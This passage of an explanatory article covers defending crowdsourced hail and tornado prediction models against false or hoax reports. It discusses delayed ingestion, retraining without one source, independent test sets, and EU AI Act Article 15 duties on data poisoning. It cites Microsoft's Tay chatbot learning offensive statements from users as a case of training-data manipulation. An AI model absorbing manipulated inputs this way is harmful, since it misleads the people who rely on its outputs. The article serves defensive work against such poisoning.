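Waiting before adding new reports to the training data gives people time to find mistakes. Cinà and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned offensive statements from its conversations with users. A hazard model rarely needs to learn so quickly. With a three-month delay, researchers could usually use the reviewed entries in Storm Data, though this would help less with hail than with tornadoes.

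### Retraining without one source

A researcher who has recorded the source of each report can retrain the model without one source and compare the predictions. Suppose leaving out an app that supplied 5% of the reports lowers the predicted chance that a weak evening storm will produce hail from 6% to 4%. The researcher should then retrain the model several more times, each time leaving out a random 5% of the reports instead. If the predicted chance stays between 5.8% and 6.2% in those runs, the app's reports clearly have an unusual effect on the model.

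That effect could also come from true reports. The app's users may live in places where nobody else reports, in which case the model needs their data. The test shows where to look for corroborating evidence, such as radar or damage photographs.

Becker and colleagues similarly removed implausible mPING reports, but they identified them by temperature rather than by sender. Their result therefore supports cleaning the data but doesn't show which users were unreliable.

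### A test set that hoaxers can't reach

These defences do little good if the researcher tests the model on the same doubtful reports. Isaac and Reno suggest using random subsets of contributors for the test data as well, but an independent test set is better, because if 5% of a crowd's reports are false, about 5% of a random subset will be false too.

Researchers could test the model against damage surveys for tornadoes and automatic sensors, like those in Switzerland, for hail. Surveys are also biased, because teams look mainly where there were warnings or damage reports. A test that included only surveyed tornadoes couldn't measure false alarms, so it also needs storms without tornadoes, ideally ones that passed over places where a tornado would have left obvious damage.

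Such a test set will usually be small. If a model detects 70 of 100 surveyed tornadoes, its true hit rate could plausibly be from about 61% to 79%, so a small loss of skill from false reports would be hard to see. Comparing two versions of the model on the same storms is a more sensitive test, because the easy and difficult cases are the same for both.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to protect them against data poisoning. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must include measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data. The article doesn't prescribe a method, so truth discovery, partitioned training and careful human checks might all help a provider comply.

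Article 15 also covers honest errors and feedback loops. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must reduce the risk that its biased outputs influence its future inputs. This could apply to a model if its warnings prompt people to look for hail and its next version is trained on their reports.

Most hazard-warning models probably fall outside the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude general disaster forecasting, including systems that monitor the weather, identify flood-prone areas or scan social media for early signs of a disaster. A model is high-risk if its purpose is to decide when or where to send emergency services. The Commission's example is a wildfire system that automatically dispatches firefighters or clearly recommends where to send them.

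The draft also exempts some tools that help prepare for an emergency, such as one that interprets flood risk so that human analysts and a commander can decide where to place equipment in advance. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but must document its reasons and register the system. Preparatory information could be hard to distinguish from a clear recommendation, since a busy commander may follow either.

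A flood model could also be high-risk as part of critical infrastructure. The draft gives the example of a system that protects roads by using live water levels to manage locks. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), this category applies only if the operator is an officially designated critical entity and the AI directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm.

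These rules depend on what the model is for, not on how many people a false warning could affect. The data-poisoning duty would cover a system that dispatches two fire engines but might not cover a public tornado forecast that sends a whole city to shelter.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for emergency dispatch, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). The Commission took comments on its draft guidelines until 23 July 2026 (European Commission, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026) and does not appear to have adopted a final version.

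Stand-alone systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new storm reports would count as such a change. Public authorities, which would include most national weather services, have until 2 August 2030 to make their existing high-risk systems comply.
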